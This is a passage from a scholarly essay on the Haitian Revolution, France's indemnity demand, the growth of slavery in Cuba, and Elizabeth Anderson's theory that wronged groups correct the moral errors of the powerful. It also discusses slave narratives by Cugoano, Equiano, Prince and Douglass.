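The revolution was a powerful form of feedback, and ships carried news of it within weeks, but the people who received the news misread it. A slave revolt is evidence that slaves object to slavery, but someone who believes that slaves cannot form such an objection will take it as evidence of a conspiracy. This weakens the mechanism that Railton and Cohen describe, because unrest will not lead people to give a group's interests more weight if they attribute the unrest to somebody else.

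Trouillot says that eighteenth-century Europeans could not have thought as people do now, and he does not blame them for failing to. He says that even the far left in France and England had no conceptual frame for what was happening. This goes somewhat too far. In 1790 Sonthonax predicted in print that an African would one day help make laws in the French assembly, and Belley took his seat there less than four years later. Trouillot could answer that Sonthonax imagined Frenchmen granting Africans a place, whereas the Haitians took a country for themselves. That distinction seems fair, and it narrows his claim.

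Trouillot notes that the planters' representatives believed the first reports of the revolt because they had better information and the most to lose. Francisco de Arango y Parreño, who represented Havana's planters at the Spanish court, learned of the revolt in November 1791 and quickly wrote a paper for the king. He accepted that the slaves had risen and that the French colony might be ruined, but it did not occur to him that these facts counted against slavery. He recommended that Cuba take over the colony's sugar trade.

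### Whose ideals the revolution served

Many historians, including Nesbitt, have described the revolution as fulfilling French principles. In their account, the Declaration of the Rights of Man promised liberty to everyone, the French applied it only to some, and the slaves of Saint-Domingue made them keep the promise. French troops found pamphlets about the rights of man on some of the first rebels they captured, which is evidence for this account.

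Getachew objects that this casts the rebels as carrying out other people's ideas. It also misdescribes what they suffered, because it treats slavery as exclusion from a good political order, which admission to that order would cure. French colonial law did more than exclude slaves. It treated them as persons when punishing them and as property when they might have testified against a master. Getachew calls this domination, and she thinks the slaves' ideals grew out of their attempts to escape it.

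She finds the first ideal in what former slaves did with their freedom. They left the plantations, took over abandoned land and grew food for themselves. When officials sent them back to the estates, they demanded shorter hours, equal pay for women and plots of their own. For them, freedom meant control over their own labour, which a wage on the old plantation did not provide. The second ideal was collective. After 1802 it was obvious that France could take back any liberty it had granted, and Haitians concluded that they needed a state of their own to stay free.

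The constitution of 1805 shows both what the revolution changed and what it hardened. It abolished slavery forever and barred white people from owning land, so that nobody would have to work for a former master. It also declared that all Haitians would be known as black, including the Germans and Poles who had settled there and some white women who had become citizens. The historian Susan Buck-Morss regards this constitution as a retreat into racial nationalism. Getachew replies that "black" had become a political term for people who resisted slavery, which would explain why the constitution could count Poles as black.

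Her argument matters for the resistance view because it has rebels helping to work out what justice requires, as well as making injustice harder to sustain. It fits the peasants better than the generals. Both wanted autonomy in some sense, but the generals secured the nation's autonomy partly by forcing peasants back onto the estates. The new ideals also reached few people outside Haiti, except where the Haitian state acted on them.

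Haiti's constitution of 1816, which applied in the southern republic, offered asylum to Africans and Indians and promised them citizenship after a year's residence. Haitian ships stopped slavers at sea and freed the captives. Some six to thirteen thousand African Americans emigrated to Haiti. President Alexandre Pétion twice sheltered Simón Bolívar, who was fighting to free Venezuela from Spain, and gave him soldiers and ammunition. In return, Pétion asked him to free the slaves in the territory he liberated. Bolívar offered freedom to slaves who would join his army, but the landowners around him resisted broader emancipation, and Venezuela did not abolish slavery until 1854.

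### The price of recognition

Independent Haiti had few allies. The United States stopped trading with it for several years from 1806, and refused to recognise it until 1862, after the Southern states had left Congress. On 17 April 1825, Charles X of France issued an ordinance offering recognition. In return, he demanded 150 million gold francs, in five equal payments, to compensate the former owners of land and slaves, and a halving of customs duties on French trade. According to the historian Marlene Daut, cited by Al Jazeera, his envoy arrived with fourteen warships carrying more than 500 guns. President Jean-Pierre Boyer accepted the terms.

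Haiti could not raise even the first 30 million francs and borrowed it from French bankers, who kept 6 million for themselves. Haitians call the indemnity and the loan together the "double debt". In 1838 France reduced the indemnity to 90 million francs (Le Relief Haïti, *The French Parliament Examines the Process of Restituting the Double Debt*). Sources give either 1947 or 1952 as the year Haiti finished paying off the associated loans. The New York Times has estimated that Haiti paid about $560 million in today's money and lost between $21 billion and $115 billion in growth. The range is wide because the estimate depends heavily on assumptions about what Haiti would have done with the money. F. Thomas pointed out, in proceedings published by the French research centre CREDA (2025), that the burden fell mainly on the peasants, who were largely former slaves and their children.

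The indemnity shows the limits of Haiti's leverage. Haiti's army had beaten an invasion, but it could not protect the ports from a fleet or make other countries trade on fair terms. The demand also shows how little the French government had learned from its defeat, since twenty-one years after independence it still thought the former slaveholders were the ones owed compensation.

### The French-Haitian commission

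On the 200th anniversary of the ordinance, President Emmanuel Macron announced a joint commission of historians to study the indemnity's effects and make recommendations (AFP, *"Haitian Debt": A Commission of French and Haitian Historians Will Make "Recommendations"*, 2025). He acknowledged an injustice but did not mention repayment. The commission had published nothing by February 2026, when *Tension and Uncertainty Mark the Work of the CNHRR and Franco-Haitian Commission* (Odigène, 2026) described friction over funding between the commission and Haiti's own committee on restitution. The historian Gusti-Klara Gaillard-Pourchet, a member of the commission's Haitian section, publicly disputed parts of that article. In July the deputy Pierre-Yves Cadalen asked the French government who else was working on the commission and why it had not made its progress public (*Commission historique franco-haïtienne*,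 2026).

Macron said in May that he would receive the historians' work in December, according to Boursorama's *Esclavage: Macron soutient l'abrogation du "Code noir"* (2026). The report was still pending in November, and Parliament moved ahead without it. On 3 December 2026 the National Assembly passed a bill, by 134 votes to none with 49 abstentions, that would set up a committee to assess the sums France owes Haiti and study how to return them (LCP's *Esclavage*, 2026). The bill creates no right to payment and still has to pass the Senate, where its chances are uncertain, according to HaitiLibre's *Haïti - Rançon de la France* (2026).

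French schools have also been slow to teach the revolution. The general history programme for middle schools left it out until 18 November 2026, when an education council voted to add it, along with Louverture and the rebel slaves. The Fondation pour la mémoire de l'esclavage, which first complained of the omission in 2020, welcomed the decision in *Toussaint Louverture fait son entrée dans les programmes scolaires français du collège* (2026).

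### Sugar and slavery move elsewhere

Within days of Arango's paper, the Spanish crown extended Cuba's open trade in slaves for six years, as he had wanted. The price of sugar rose as Saint-Domingue's plantations burned, and Cuban planters hired French refugees who knew how to run large mills. Censuses counted fewer than 90,000 slaves in Cuba in 1792 and about 287,000 in 1827. In *Freedom's Mirror* (2014), the historian Ada Ferrer describes how slavery expanded in Cuba as it collapsed in Saint-Domingue, some fifty miles away. Cuban planters talked constantly about Haiti. They wanted its wealth without its revolution, so they kept buying people and increased surveillance to guard against revolt.

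Cuban slaves and free black people talked about Haiti too. In 1812 the authorities in Havana executed José Antonio Aponte, a free black carpenter whom they accused of leading a conspiracy against slavery. Witnesses said he had shown his associates portraits of Haitian leaders. So Haiti's example gave hope to people with little leverage, but their rulers also took it as a reason to keep them from gaining more.

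In the model from the first section, resistance in Haiti increased the gain from slavery (G) in Cuba, because each Haitian sugar estate that stopped producing made a Cuban one more profitable. Victims who win locally can therefore leave victims elsewhere worse off, at least while customers still want the product and do not care who makes it.

Something similar happened in North America. Napoleon had wanted Louisiana partly as a source of food and timber for Saint-Domingue. After losing his army there, he had less use for Louisiana and sold it to the United States in 1803. Planters soon filled its southern part with sugar and cotton estates. Several Southern states had banned the import of slaves from the Caribbean for fear that they would bring the revolution with them, but South Carolina reopened its slave trade with Africa in 1803 and imported some 40,000 people before Congress closed the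 trade in 1808. In 1806 Virginia passed a law that required newly freed people to leave the state within a year. Haiti does not explain the law by itself, because legislators were also thinking of a conspiracy that an enslaved blacksmith named Gabriel had organised near Richmond in 1800.

### Whether the example helped abolition

In Britain, both sides of the debate over the slave trade used the revolution as evidence. Defenders of the trade said that talk of abolition had caused the revolt. Abolitionists answered that newly enslaved Africans were the most likely to rebel, and that the trade kept bringing more of them to Jamaica. In early 1792, friends urged Wilberforce to postpone his motion against the trade because the news from Saint-Domingue had frightened people. He went ahead, and the House of Commons voted that April to end the trade gradually, but the Lords let the measure die. The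 lawyer James Stephen, in *The Crisis of the Sugar Colonies* (1802), warned that people who had once been free would fight to the end against a return to slavery, and Leclerc's defeat soon proved him right.

This was an argument from danger, as Douglass said, but he did not mention that it was an argument only for ending imports, so that the existing slaves would be easier to control. A member of Parliament could accept all of it in 1807, vote to abolish the trade, and go on supporting slavery.

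Historians disagree about how much any of this mattered. In *The Limits of Example* (2001), the American historian Seymour Drescher doubts that Haiti did much to advance abolition in Britain. The timing supports his view. The public sent Parliament 519 petitions against the slave trade in 1792, more than ever before, but the campaign behind them had started years before the revolt. In France, where abolitionists had no comparable following, their opponents could easily reply to them for a generation by recalling Saint-Domingue.

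David Geggus, who edited that volume, finds the revolution's influence ambivalent. It encouraged slaves, alarmed their owners, and supplied evidence to people who already disagreed about slavery. Even among rebels its influence is hard to isolate. Geggus found that many conspiracies and revolts of the period began with a rumour that a distant king or parliament had granted freedom and that the local masters were hiding it. Those rebels were hoping for help from a king or parliament as much as they were following Haiti's example.

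Drescher and Geggus describe the revolution's effects on people who were free to draw their own conclusions, and who mostly fitted it to what they already believed or wanted. Haitians used their leverage to end slavery in Saint-Domingue in 1793 without waiting for those people to agree. France finally ended slavery in Guadeloupe and Martinique fifty-five years later, and Spain ended it in Cuba ninety-three years later. But Haitians could not use that leverage to make the French, the Cubans or the Virginians see why the slaves had fought.

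## The view that the powerful must be taught by those they wrong

When French politicians heard that slaves had risen in Saint-Domingue, they looked for a royalist or a British agent behind the revolt. Elizabeth Anderson thinks that such errors come with power, that the powerful seldom correct them by thinking harder, and that the people they wrong have to correct them. In *Moral bias and corrective practices* (2015), she bases this argument mainly on the American debate over slavery, and she has extended it in lectures on British abolition and the labour of freed people.

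### Why compliance looks like consent

Anderson is broadly a contractualist, meaning she takes moral rules to be those everyone could agree to live under. What people can accept is partly a question of fact, so nobody can settle it alone. She told the Prindle Institute for Ethics that philosophers are badly placed to answer it, because they are few and unlike most of humanity. Michele Moody-Adams argues similarly in *Making Space for Justice* that philosophers have no special authority in the pursuit of justice and that progressive movements carry out moral inquiry of their own.

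Powerful people are in a worse position than philosophers to discover their own moral mistakes. Suppose a planter orders everyone into the field by sunrise and whips anyone who objects. The whippings suppress the complaints that would be evidence against the rule, so he sees people obey every morning and can easily conclude that they accept it.

Agnes Tam, in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, explains that Anderson takes the psychology behind this view from Dewey. People who can enforce their wishes and answer to nobody find it very hard to tell what they want from what is right. Often without noticing, they distort the facts or the principle until the principle no longer seems to apply to them. After emancipation, for example, white observers saw freed people growing food instead of sugar and refusing to work long hours, and put this down to laziness. They admired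 men who were their own masters but did not recognise that the freed people were trying to become the same.

### The Golden Rule in the slavery debate

American abolitionists often appealed to the Golden Rule, which tells people to treat others as they would want to be treated. No slaveholder wanted to be a slave, so the rule seemed to condemn slavery. But slaveholders knew the rule too. James Henley Thornwell, a Presbyterian minister in South Carolina, preached in 1850 that it required a master to treat his slaves as he would think himself entitled to be treated if he were a slave. This reading forbids cruelty but permits slavery.

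Thornwell's reading was convenient, but it exploited a real gap in the Golden Rule. A judge would not want to go to prison, yet few people think the rule forbids him to sentence a thief. Anyone who imagines changing places with another person has to decide which facts about that person's situation to keep fixed, and the rule gives no guidance. Before abolitionists could use the rule against slavery, they had to show that slavery was unlike lawful punishment or a parent's authority, which the two sides disputed.

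Anderson makes the same criticism of reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. She argues that the method did not clearly favour the abolitionists, because many white abolitionists shared their opponents' racism, respect for authority and literal reading of the Bible. Someone who started from those premises could defend slavery without contradicting themselves.

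She may somewhat underrate the power of argument. By about 1780 most Quaker slaveholders in Pennsylvania had freed their slaves, after other Quakers such as John Woolman had spent decades urging them to. But the Quakers had also begun to expel members who refused, so even this example combines persuasion with pressure.

### Claims and arguments

Anderson's remedy is contention, by which she means complaining about the rules one lives under, demanding different ones, and disrupting the ordinary working of the old ones. She thinks conversation alone is too easy to ignore, and recalls that segregationists in the American South were happy to set aside a table and let people talk forever. Slaves on French Caribbean plantations, by contrast, resisted until officials took notice of their masters' abuses and, according to Tam, granted them free Saturday afternoons and a right to make formal complaints.

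The oppressed have to take part in correcting the powerful, partly because they know more about their own condition than the powerful do. White abolitionists tended to describe slavery as cruelty and deprivation, and conclude that they owed slaves pity and protection. Black abolitionists replied that they wanted full political and legal rights. Slaves who freed themselves and fought as soldiers also made it harder to maintain that black people were unfit for freedom.

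Anderson also thinks that the form of a demand matters. A visitor who tells a slaveholder that forced labour causes great suffering is making an argument about third parties. The slaveholder can agree that suffering is bad, weigh it against his debts and the price of cotton, and still decide the question himself. If one of his slaves says "you owe me my wages", the slave is making a second-person claim, a term from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. The slave is asserting that he has the authority to demand something and that the slaveholder must answer to him. The slaveholder cannot discuss the debt without treating the slave as someone he might owe.

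In August 1865 Jourdon Anderson, a former slave living in Ohio, dictated a letter to the Tennessee colonel who had owned him and now wanted him back as a worker. Jourdon said he would test the colonel's sincerity by asking for back pay. He claimed 25 dollars a month for his own thirty-two years of work and two dollars a week for his wife's twenty, a total of 11,680 dollars. He offered to deduct the cost of their clothes, three doctor's visits and one pulled tooth. Newspapers printed the letter, but there is no known record that the colonel paid. The colonel had no need to answer, because Jourdon was out of his reach and had no way to collect. For this reason, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson wants claims to come with disruption that makes them hard to ignore.

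### Condorcet's two timetables

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, attacked slavery in a 1781 book published under the name of an invented Swiss pastor. He called slavery a crime but proposed to end it slowly. Under his plan, children born to slaves after the law passed would have to serve their mothers' owners until the age of thirty-five. In a 1790 essay he demanded immediate political rights for women and wrote that anyone who votes against another person's rights, whatever that person's religion, colour or sex, has given up his own.

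Anderson treats these proposals as something close to a controlled comparison. The same man applied the same principle to two groups but made only the black group wait. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics programme, the presenter says the man feared economic collapse and the ruin of slaveholders, but Tam says he did not rest his case on economics. In her account, he imagined that freed slaves would form mobs and take revenge, and that they first needed their masters to teach them to use freedom responsibly. He knew that many of these masters were rapists and murderers.

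The comparison suggests bias but does not prove it. Condorcet could have answered that letting women vote carried fewer risks than freeing half a million people in a colony full of armed planters. But he was making predictions about people he had never consulted, and that counts against him. He knew educated women well, and in 1786 he married one, the philosopher Sophie de Grouchy, but nobody who had worked in the cane fields was in a position to contradict him.

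Freed people were later able to contradict such predictions. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) compares Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, where governments and former owners tried different systems of wage labour after slavery. She concludes that in all three countries freed people contested the terms and won more freedom than many white abolitionists' principles would have given them. Much compulsion remained, including by Haitian generals against Haitian peasants.

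### The traffic north

Anderson's other main example is that slaves escaped north while almost no Northern workers went south to become slaves, which contradicted the claim that slaves lived better than Northern wage workers. The difference in risk makes this evidence stronger, because people who fled north risked being hunted with dogs, whipped and permanently separated from their families, while a Northern labourer could have taken a train south in safety.

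The 1850 census counted only 1,011 fugitives in a year, out of about 3.2 million slaves. That figure doesn't show that slaves were content, as a slaveholder might have concluded, because the number of escapes depended on patrols and distance as well as on how much people wanted to leave. Comparing the number of people who fled slavery with the number who sought it avoids that problem. There were a few apparent exceptions to the movement away from slavery. In the 1850s, some free black people petitioned Southern courts and legislatures for permission to become slaves. Emily West found in *Family or Freedom* (2012) that many of them did so to stay with enslaved relatives when their states threatened to expel free black residents, not because they preferred slavery to freedom.

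The escapes refute a factual claim about who was better off. Anderson needs her contractualism to get from there to the conclusion that slavery was wrong. If moral rules are those that everyone could accept, then people running away from a set of rules is evidence that not everyone could accept it.

### Disruption as evidence and as pressure

Anderson treats disruption as both evidence and pressure, since a runaway slave contradicted his owner's claims and also deprived the owner of a worker. She thinks the evidence is usually not enough without the pressure, because the powerful "won't really listen to reason" while they can still routinely get what they want. In the earlier model's terms, contention raises the expected cost of a practice (pC), which makes the deciders attend to the victims and give their harm more weight (w).

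But pressure can change people's behavior without teaching them anything. In Anderson's own account of the civil rights movement, Northern businesses saw televised violence against protesters, worried about their image, and pressed the Southern branches of department stores to desegregate. An executive could do that just to protect sales. To show that disruption taught him something, one would need to see how he behaved after the protests stopped, and Anderson seldom distinguishes learning from yielding to pressure.

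People can also organise for bad causes. In *Interview by Simon Cushing* (Anderson 2014), Cushing pointed out that the American gun lobby uses methods that British abolitionists pioneered. Anderson agreed that social movements are not inherently progressive and suggested asking whether a movement speaks truth to power. This test helps with slavery, where it is obvious who held the power. It is less useful when both sides see themselves as the underdog, and it requires us to know already which side is telling the truth.

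In the same interview, Anderson gave an example of moral learning that depended much less on disruption. She thought attitudes to gay people changed quickly partly because gay men and women came out to relatives, friends and colleagues who already trusted them. They also organised, but their listeners' affection for them partly took the place of the strikes or boycotts that other movements might use.

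### When testimony does not get through

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the British philosopher Miranda Fricker described two ways in which testimony fails. *Testimonial injustice* occurs when a listener gives a speaker too little credit because of prejudice against the speaker's group. Her main example is from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which an Alabama jury convicts Tom Robinson, a black man, of rape. He tells the truth and the evidence supports him, but the jurors will not take his word against a white woman's.

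*Hermeneutical injustice* occurs when people cannot make sense of their own experience, or explain it to others, because their group has had too little part in shaping society's concepts. Carmita Wood worked at Cornell University in the early 1970s, where a senior scientist repeatedly groped her and made sexual gestures. She became ill from the strain and resigned. When she applied for unemployment benefits, she could only cite personal reasons for leaving, and the state turned her down. She sought help from Lin Farley, who taught a Cornell course on women and work. In one of Farley's classes, every woman had lost or left a job because of how men treated her. While planning a public meeting in 1975, Wood's supporters considered several names for what had happened and chose "sexual harassment". Fricker notes that the scientist also lacked the concept, but that this did not disadvantage him.

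José Medina, a Spanish philosopher working in the United States, thinks this makes ignorance sound too passive. In *The Epistemology of Resistance* (2013) he describes *active ignorance*, which people maintain by avoiding or explaining away whatever would disturb it. A servant has to learn what her employer thinks and wants, while the employer can get by without knowing much about her and may not realise he is missing anything. Medina adds that people harmed by a practice often describe it to one another in terms that others are not yet willing to adopt. The women in Farley's class, for instance, recognised one another's stories before they had a name for them.

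Samuel Cartwright, a doctor in Louisiana, is an extreme case of active ignorance. In 1851 he claimed that slaves who ran away had a disease he called drapetomania. This let him accept that people were escaping and still learn nothing from it, because he would have seen any further escapes as more cases of the disease.

Sometimes the listener believes the witness and does nothing. C. L. R. James gives an example in *The Black Jacobins* (1938). In 1788 fourteen slaves in Saint-Domingue reported that their master, a planter named Le Jeune, had killed four people and tortured two women with fire. Officials went to his plantation and found the two women alive, in chains and badly burned. Neighbouring planters asked the authorities to give each of the fourteen fifty lashes for complaining, and the courts let Le Jeune go. The slaves had used a formal channel of the kind Anderson counts as a gain,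 and investigators had confirmed what they said. Planters feared that they would lose control if a slave's word could convict a master, so they would have felt more threatened by the fourteen if the slaves had been more credible.

### Kitcher's search for complaints

Fricker's main remedy is for listeners to become alert to their own prejudices. Philip Kitcher, a British philosopher who taught at Columbia University, wants institutions to do more. In *Moral Progress* (2021) he considers the abolition of slavery, wider opportunities for women, and the acceptance of same-sex love. Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress* reports his view that these changes were needlessly slow and unsteady, though acceptance of same-sex love came much faster than the other two. He thinks societies could do better by deliberately looking for moral problems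 instead of waiting for a movement to force them to.

He calls his method *democratic contractualism*. It takes as its model an ideal conversation that includes everyone whom a practice might affect, in which all have the best available information and regard one another with sympathy and as equals. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) compares the procedure to a well-run meeting:

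1. Someone who wants relief from a situation puts it forward as a problem.
2. The participants decide whether it is urgent enough to take up.
3. They propose responses and try them out.
4. The matter closes when everyone affected would endorse the result.

A change counts as progress if people would keep it through all later rounds of the same process. No society can hold this conversation with everyone, so real institutions would have to approximate it. They would hear complaints that people now ignore and regularly review existing restrictions, even if nobody had complained.

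Kitcher's proposal would help victims whom nobody has bothered to ask. It would do less for Le Jeune's slaves, because the ideal conversation starts with mutual sympathy, which the planters lacked. Kitcher describes a good hearing, and Anderson's account of contention helps to explain how people might obtain one. Someone has to set up the institution and protect those who use it, or complaining may only get them beaten.

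### Victims who do not complain

Kitcher's regular reviews are meant for cases of what he calls "false consciousness", in which a society reserves certain ways of life for one group and at least some of the people it excludes agree that such lives are not for them. Other philosophers speak of *adaptive preferences*, wants that people have scaled down to fit what they can get. The economist Amartya Sen cites a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Among widowers, 48.5 per cent said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of widows. Sen thought the widows reported less illness because they had learned to expect little and to regard poor health as normal, not because they were healthier.

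This is a serious problem for any view that relies on victims to speak up. If people can get used to almost anything, their silence is weak evidence that they are well treated, but that is no reason to dismiss the protests that do occur. Silence may also conceal dissent. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), the political scientist James C. Scott collected evidence that subordinate people often flatter their superiors in public and mock them in private. The widows may likewise have told the investigators what they thought a widow ought to say.

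Reviewers who overrule people's stated wishes need some basis for doing so. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* argues that this basis is hard to find if progress is simply whatever the right procedure produces. When everyone accepts a restriction, nobody may raise it for discussion, and calling it illegitimate seems to require a standard from outside the discussion. The paper leaves open whether a purely procedural theory can succeed. A practical answer, in the spirit of Anderson's argument about escape, is to remove the restriction and see what people do. Women entered universities and professions in large numbers once they could, which suggests that many who had not protested would have liked the chance.

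### Victims who disagree or choose badly

Victims also disagree with one another. At a national convention of black Americans in Buffalo in 1843, Henry Highland Garnet, a minister who had escaped from slavery as a child, called on slaves to stop working and to resist, even if they died for it. Douglass spoke against him because he feared it would lead to a hopeless uprising. The convention declined to endorse Garnet's address by 19 votes to 18. Fourteen years later, in Canandaigua, Douglass sounded much more like Garnet. A white listener in 1843 who wanted to be guided by the oppressed would have had to choose between the two men.

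Wronged people can also be mistaken about remedies. Many of the African Americans who moved to Haiti in the 1820s disliked what they found and returned within a few years. Dewey's remark about the shoe allows for this, since the wearer knows where it pinches but may not know how to mend it. Anderson responds by treating remedies as experiments in living, in which people try an arrangement and those who live under it say whether they can accept it. Garnet and Douglass agreed about slavery but disagreed about tactics, so their quarrel gave slaveholders no reason to doubt their complaint.

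### A theory built on a few cases

Anderson's general claims rest on a few episodes, most of them about slavery and nearly all of them successes. To find out whether contention reliably teaches the powerful, one would also need to count the cases where the powerful learned nothing from it, as most of Europe learned nothing from Haiti. One would need to look for moral learning without contention too. Children and animals, for example, have gained legal protection with little or no contention of their own.

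Tam argues that the theory fails even for the campaign against the British slave trade, one of Anderson's central examples. Its founders and most of its supporters were white Britons. Black writers such as Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano took part, but they were too few to make the campaign an equal contest between slaves and slavers. Tam also denies that the British public had to learn that slavery was wrong. She thinks most people already knew but did nothing because they expected one another to accept the trade as a source of national prosperity. On her account, campaigners succeeded by making abolition a matter of national honour, so that Britons felt they owed it to one another to end the trade.

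The two philosophers also disagree about John Newton, a slave-ship captain who later wrote the words of "Amazing Grace". Anderson opens a lecture on social movements with his story. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, she presents him as a devout man who had no scruples about the trade until abolitionists began to challenge it. Tam replies that Newton may have changed his mind before the campaign started and only found the courage to say so when he published his confession in 1788. Even if Anderson is right about the date, the people who confronted Newton were other Englishmen, and years of listening to captives had not taught him what she thinks they could teach.

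Anderson could reply that the English campaigners had learned from slaves. Tam accepts that revolts on ships and plantations won over some sailors and slaveholders, and that British abolitionists took many of their arguments from conversations with former slaves. But she argues that slaves had always rebelled, so rebellion cannot explain why the breakthrough came between 1787 and 1807. This is a strong objection to the idea that slaves taught the British public by confronting it directly. It is a weaker objection to the idea that they taught a few people who then taught the rest, because former slaves had only recently begun to publish accounts of their lives in English.

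## What the narratives of formerly enslaved writers achieved

Ottobah Cugoano was among the first of these writers. Kidnappers seized him at about thirteen in what is now Ghana, and he was a slave in Grenada until an owner brought him to England in 1772. In 1787, while working as a servant to the London painter Richard Cosway, he published *Thoughts and Sentiments*, a book against slavery and the slave trade. He gave only a few pages to his own life. He recalled that the captives on his ship planned to set it on fire and die together, but a woman among them revealed the plan. In Grenada he had seen people flogged, or hit in the face to knock their teeth out, for eating a piece of sugar cane.

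Most of the book is argument. Cugoano held that a slaveholder robs his slave every day, so the slave has a duty to escape, and that everyone in Britain bore some responsibility. He demanded an end to slavery itself, while the abolition committee formed in London that year asked only for an end to the slave trade. He sent copies to George III and the politician Edmund Burke. A French translation appeared in 1788 and a shorter English version in 1791, but nobody knows how many copies he sold, and historians cannot point to any policy that the book changed. He had a clearer success the year before it was published, when he and another black Londoner learned that kidnappers had put a man named Henry Demane on a ship for the West Indies. They told the campaigner Granville Sharp, who got Demane off in time.

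Cugoano's friend Olaudah Equiano reached many more people. His *Interesting Narrative* (1789) tells of a childhood in Africa, a kidnapping, the Atlantic crossing, and years as the slave of a naval captain and then of a Quaker merchant, from whom he bought his freedom. It came out a few days before Parliament first debated abolishing the slave trade, according to the scholarly edition *Olaudah Equiano, The Interesting Narrative*. The historian John Blassingame notes in *Introduction to Volume One* that Equiano's preface was an open letter asking Parliament to abolish the trade and offering his life as evidence.

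Equiano sold his narrative by subscription, so readers paid in advance and he printed their names at the front. An anthology from the University of Virginia counts 311 names in the first edition and over a thousand in later ones, and treats the subscribers as his fellow petitioners. Dodge-Harkins explains in *The Interesting Narrative of Olaudah Equiano (1793)* that he kept his copyright instead of selling it to a bookseller, so the risk and the profits were both his. He toured Britain and Ireland to sell copies, and wrote in 1792 that he had sold 1,900 in Ireland alone. The book went through nine editions in his lifetime. He died in 1797, ten years before Parliament abolished the slave trade.

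Mary Prince was the first enslaved woman to publish an account of her life in Britain, as far as Shaw (1999) could establish in *The History of Mary Prince*. John Wood, her owner in Antigua, brought her to London in 1828, and she left his household that year. She was free in England but would become a slave again if she went home to her husband, and Wood refused to sell her freedom at any price. She told her story to the writer Susanna Strickland, and Thomas Pringle, secretary of the Anti-Slavery Society, published it in 1831 on his own responsibility.

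In *The History of Mary Prince, a West Indian Slave*, Prince describes standing in a Bermuda street at about the age of twelve while buyers handled her as a butcher handles a calf. She was sold for about £38, and her two sisters went to other owners. She later saw a pregnant woman named Hetty flogged so badly that the child was stillborn and Hetty soon died. The book had three editions in its first year. The third cost a shilling, or sixpence a copy for orders of at least twenty-five, a discount meant for antislavery societies. In 1833 Parliament voted to end slavery in most of the colonies. Prince disappears from the records that year, and nobody knows whether she ever got home.

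In his *Narrative* (1845), Frederick Douglass described seeing his aunt whipped, learning to read in secret, and fighting Edward Covey, the farmer his owner had hired him out to for a year to be broken. It is the only one of the four narratives for which reasonably good sales figures exist. About 4,500 copies had sold by the time he left for Britain that August, according to Fulkerson's *Textual Introduction*, and Blassingame puts the total at 30,000 or more by 1853. Blassingame counts twenty-one editions in six years, while Fulkerson counts only four in English in Douglass's lifetime because he treats reprints from the same plates as one edition. Sales paid for Douglass's lecture tour of Britain and Ireland, and British supporters then raised the money to buy his freedom.

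Two later books added kinds of experience that Douglass could not report. Solomon Northup, a free man from New York whom kidnappers sold into slavery in 1841, described the cotton and sugar plantations of Louisiana in *Twelve Years a Slave* (1853). In *Incidents in the Life of a Slave Girl* (1861), Harriet Jacobs wrote about her owner's sexual pursuit of her and the nearly seven years she spent hiding from him in a tiny space under a roof. She published it under a false name, and many historians took it for a novel by its white editor, Lydia Maria Child, until Jean Fagan Yellin used Jacobs's letters in the 1980s to show that Jacobs had written it.

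### The price of being believed

Douglass wrote his book because people had stopped believing his lectures. In August 1844 a Philadelphia abolitionist warned a colleague that many in the audience did not believe that a man who spoke so well had no schooling and had been a slave only six years earlier. This was an unusual form of testimonial injustice, because these listeners thought so little of slaves that his ability convinced them he had never been one.

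Frederick Douglass had been hiding his former name and his owners' names for safety, which made him sound evasive. To prove his story, he had to print those names in his 1845 Narrative, which told his owner, Thomas Auld, where to find him. He even mailed Auld a copy and challenged him to refute it. By the end of that summer Douglass was in Ireland, partly to avoid capture.

The book opened with letters from two leading white abolitionists, William Lloyd Garrison and Wendell Phillips. In *Letter from Wendell Phillips, Esq*, Phillips recalled a fable in which a lion complains that men misrepresent lions because men write the histories. Phillips was glad that the lions had begun to write. But the book included his letter because many readers would not have trusted a formerly enslaved writer's word alone.

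Such endorsements worked only on readers who trusted the endorser. Blassingame found a London reviewer who offered the two letters as proof that Douglass was genuine. But a reviewer for the *Religious Spectator* almost didn't read the book because he disliked its publishers, and a reviewer in the *New York Tribune* complained that Garrison ranted. Several sceptical reviewers in Britain and Ireland accepted that Douglass had written his own book only after they heard him speak. The eloquence that persuaded them had made Americans doubt that he had been a slave.

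Prince had much less control over her book. Pringle said Strickland wrote down everything, including repetitions, and that they then "pruned" the text without adding anything or leaving out any important fact. He questioned Prince on every detail, with help from a man who had known her in Antigua. The literary scholar Jessica Allen, discussed in Cournil's *La construction d'un discours antiabolitionniste britannique dans les années 1830*, points out that repetition in Creole speech can carry emphasis or humour. If so, Pringle cut some of Prince's meaning to make her sound more credible to English readers.

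Her supporters still wanted more evidence. Lucy Townsend, a secretary of the Birmingham women's antislavery society, wrote to ask what marks Prince's punishments had left. On 28 March 1831 Pringle's wife, her sister, Strickland and another woman examined Prince's body for the second time. Mrs Pringle reported scars across the whole of her back and what looked like deep gashes elsewhere, and Pringle printed the letter in the third edition. The scars were good evidence that someone had beaten Prince, but not of who had done it. Prince, who had described strangers handling her at a sale, had to let people inspect her again to provide this evidence.

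That November James MacQueen, a Scottish journalist who had once managed plantations in Grenada, attacked the book in *Blackwood's Magazine*. He called Prince a tool of the abolitionists and quoted two black servants who said that she was quarrelsome and sold sex. He also hinted that Pringle was sleeping with her. Pringle sued the magazine's London publisher, because MacQueen lived in Glasgow, outside the court's jurisdiction. Pringle won in February 1833 but was awarded only £5 in damages. The legal costs, which MacQueen had agreed to cover, were much higher. Cournil puts the publisher's own bill at £465. The planters MacQueen had defended for years did not help him pay, and the case ended his career as a political writer.

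Wood then sued Pringle for libel and won because Pringle could not produce witnesses from the West Indies, according to Documenting the American South's *Mary Prince*. Pringle had already dropped his plans for a fourth edition. The verdict is weak evidence that Prince lied, since the people who could have confirmed her account of Antigua lived four thousand miles away and many of them were enslaved. Prince spoke for herself as a witness in both trials, according to *The Trials of Mary Prince* (Aljoe, 2025).

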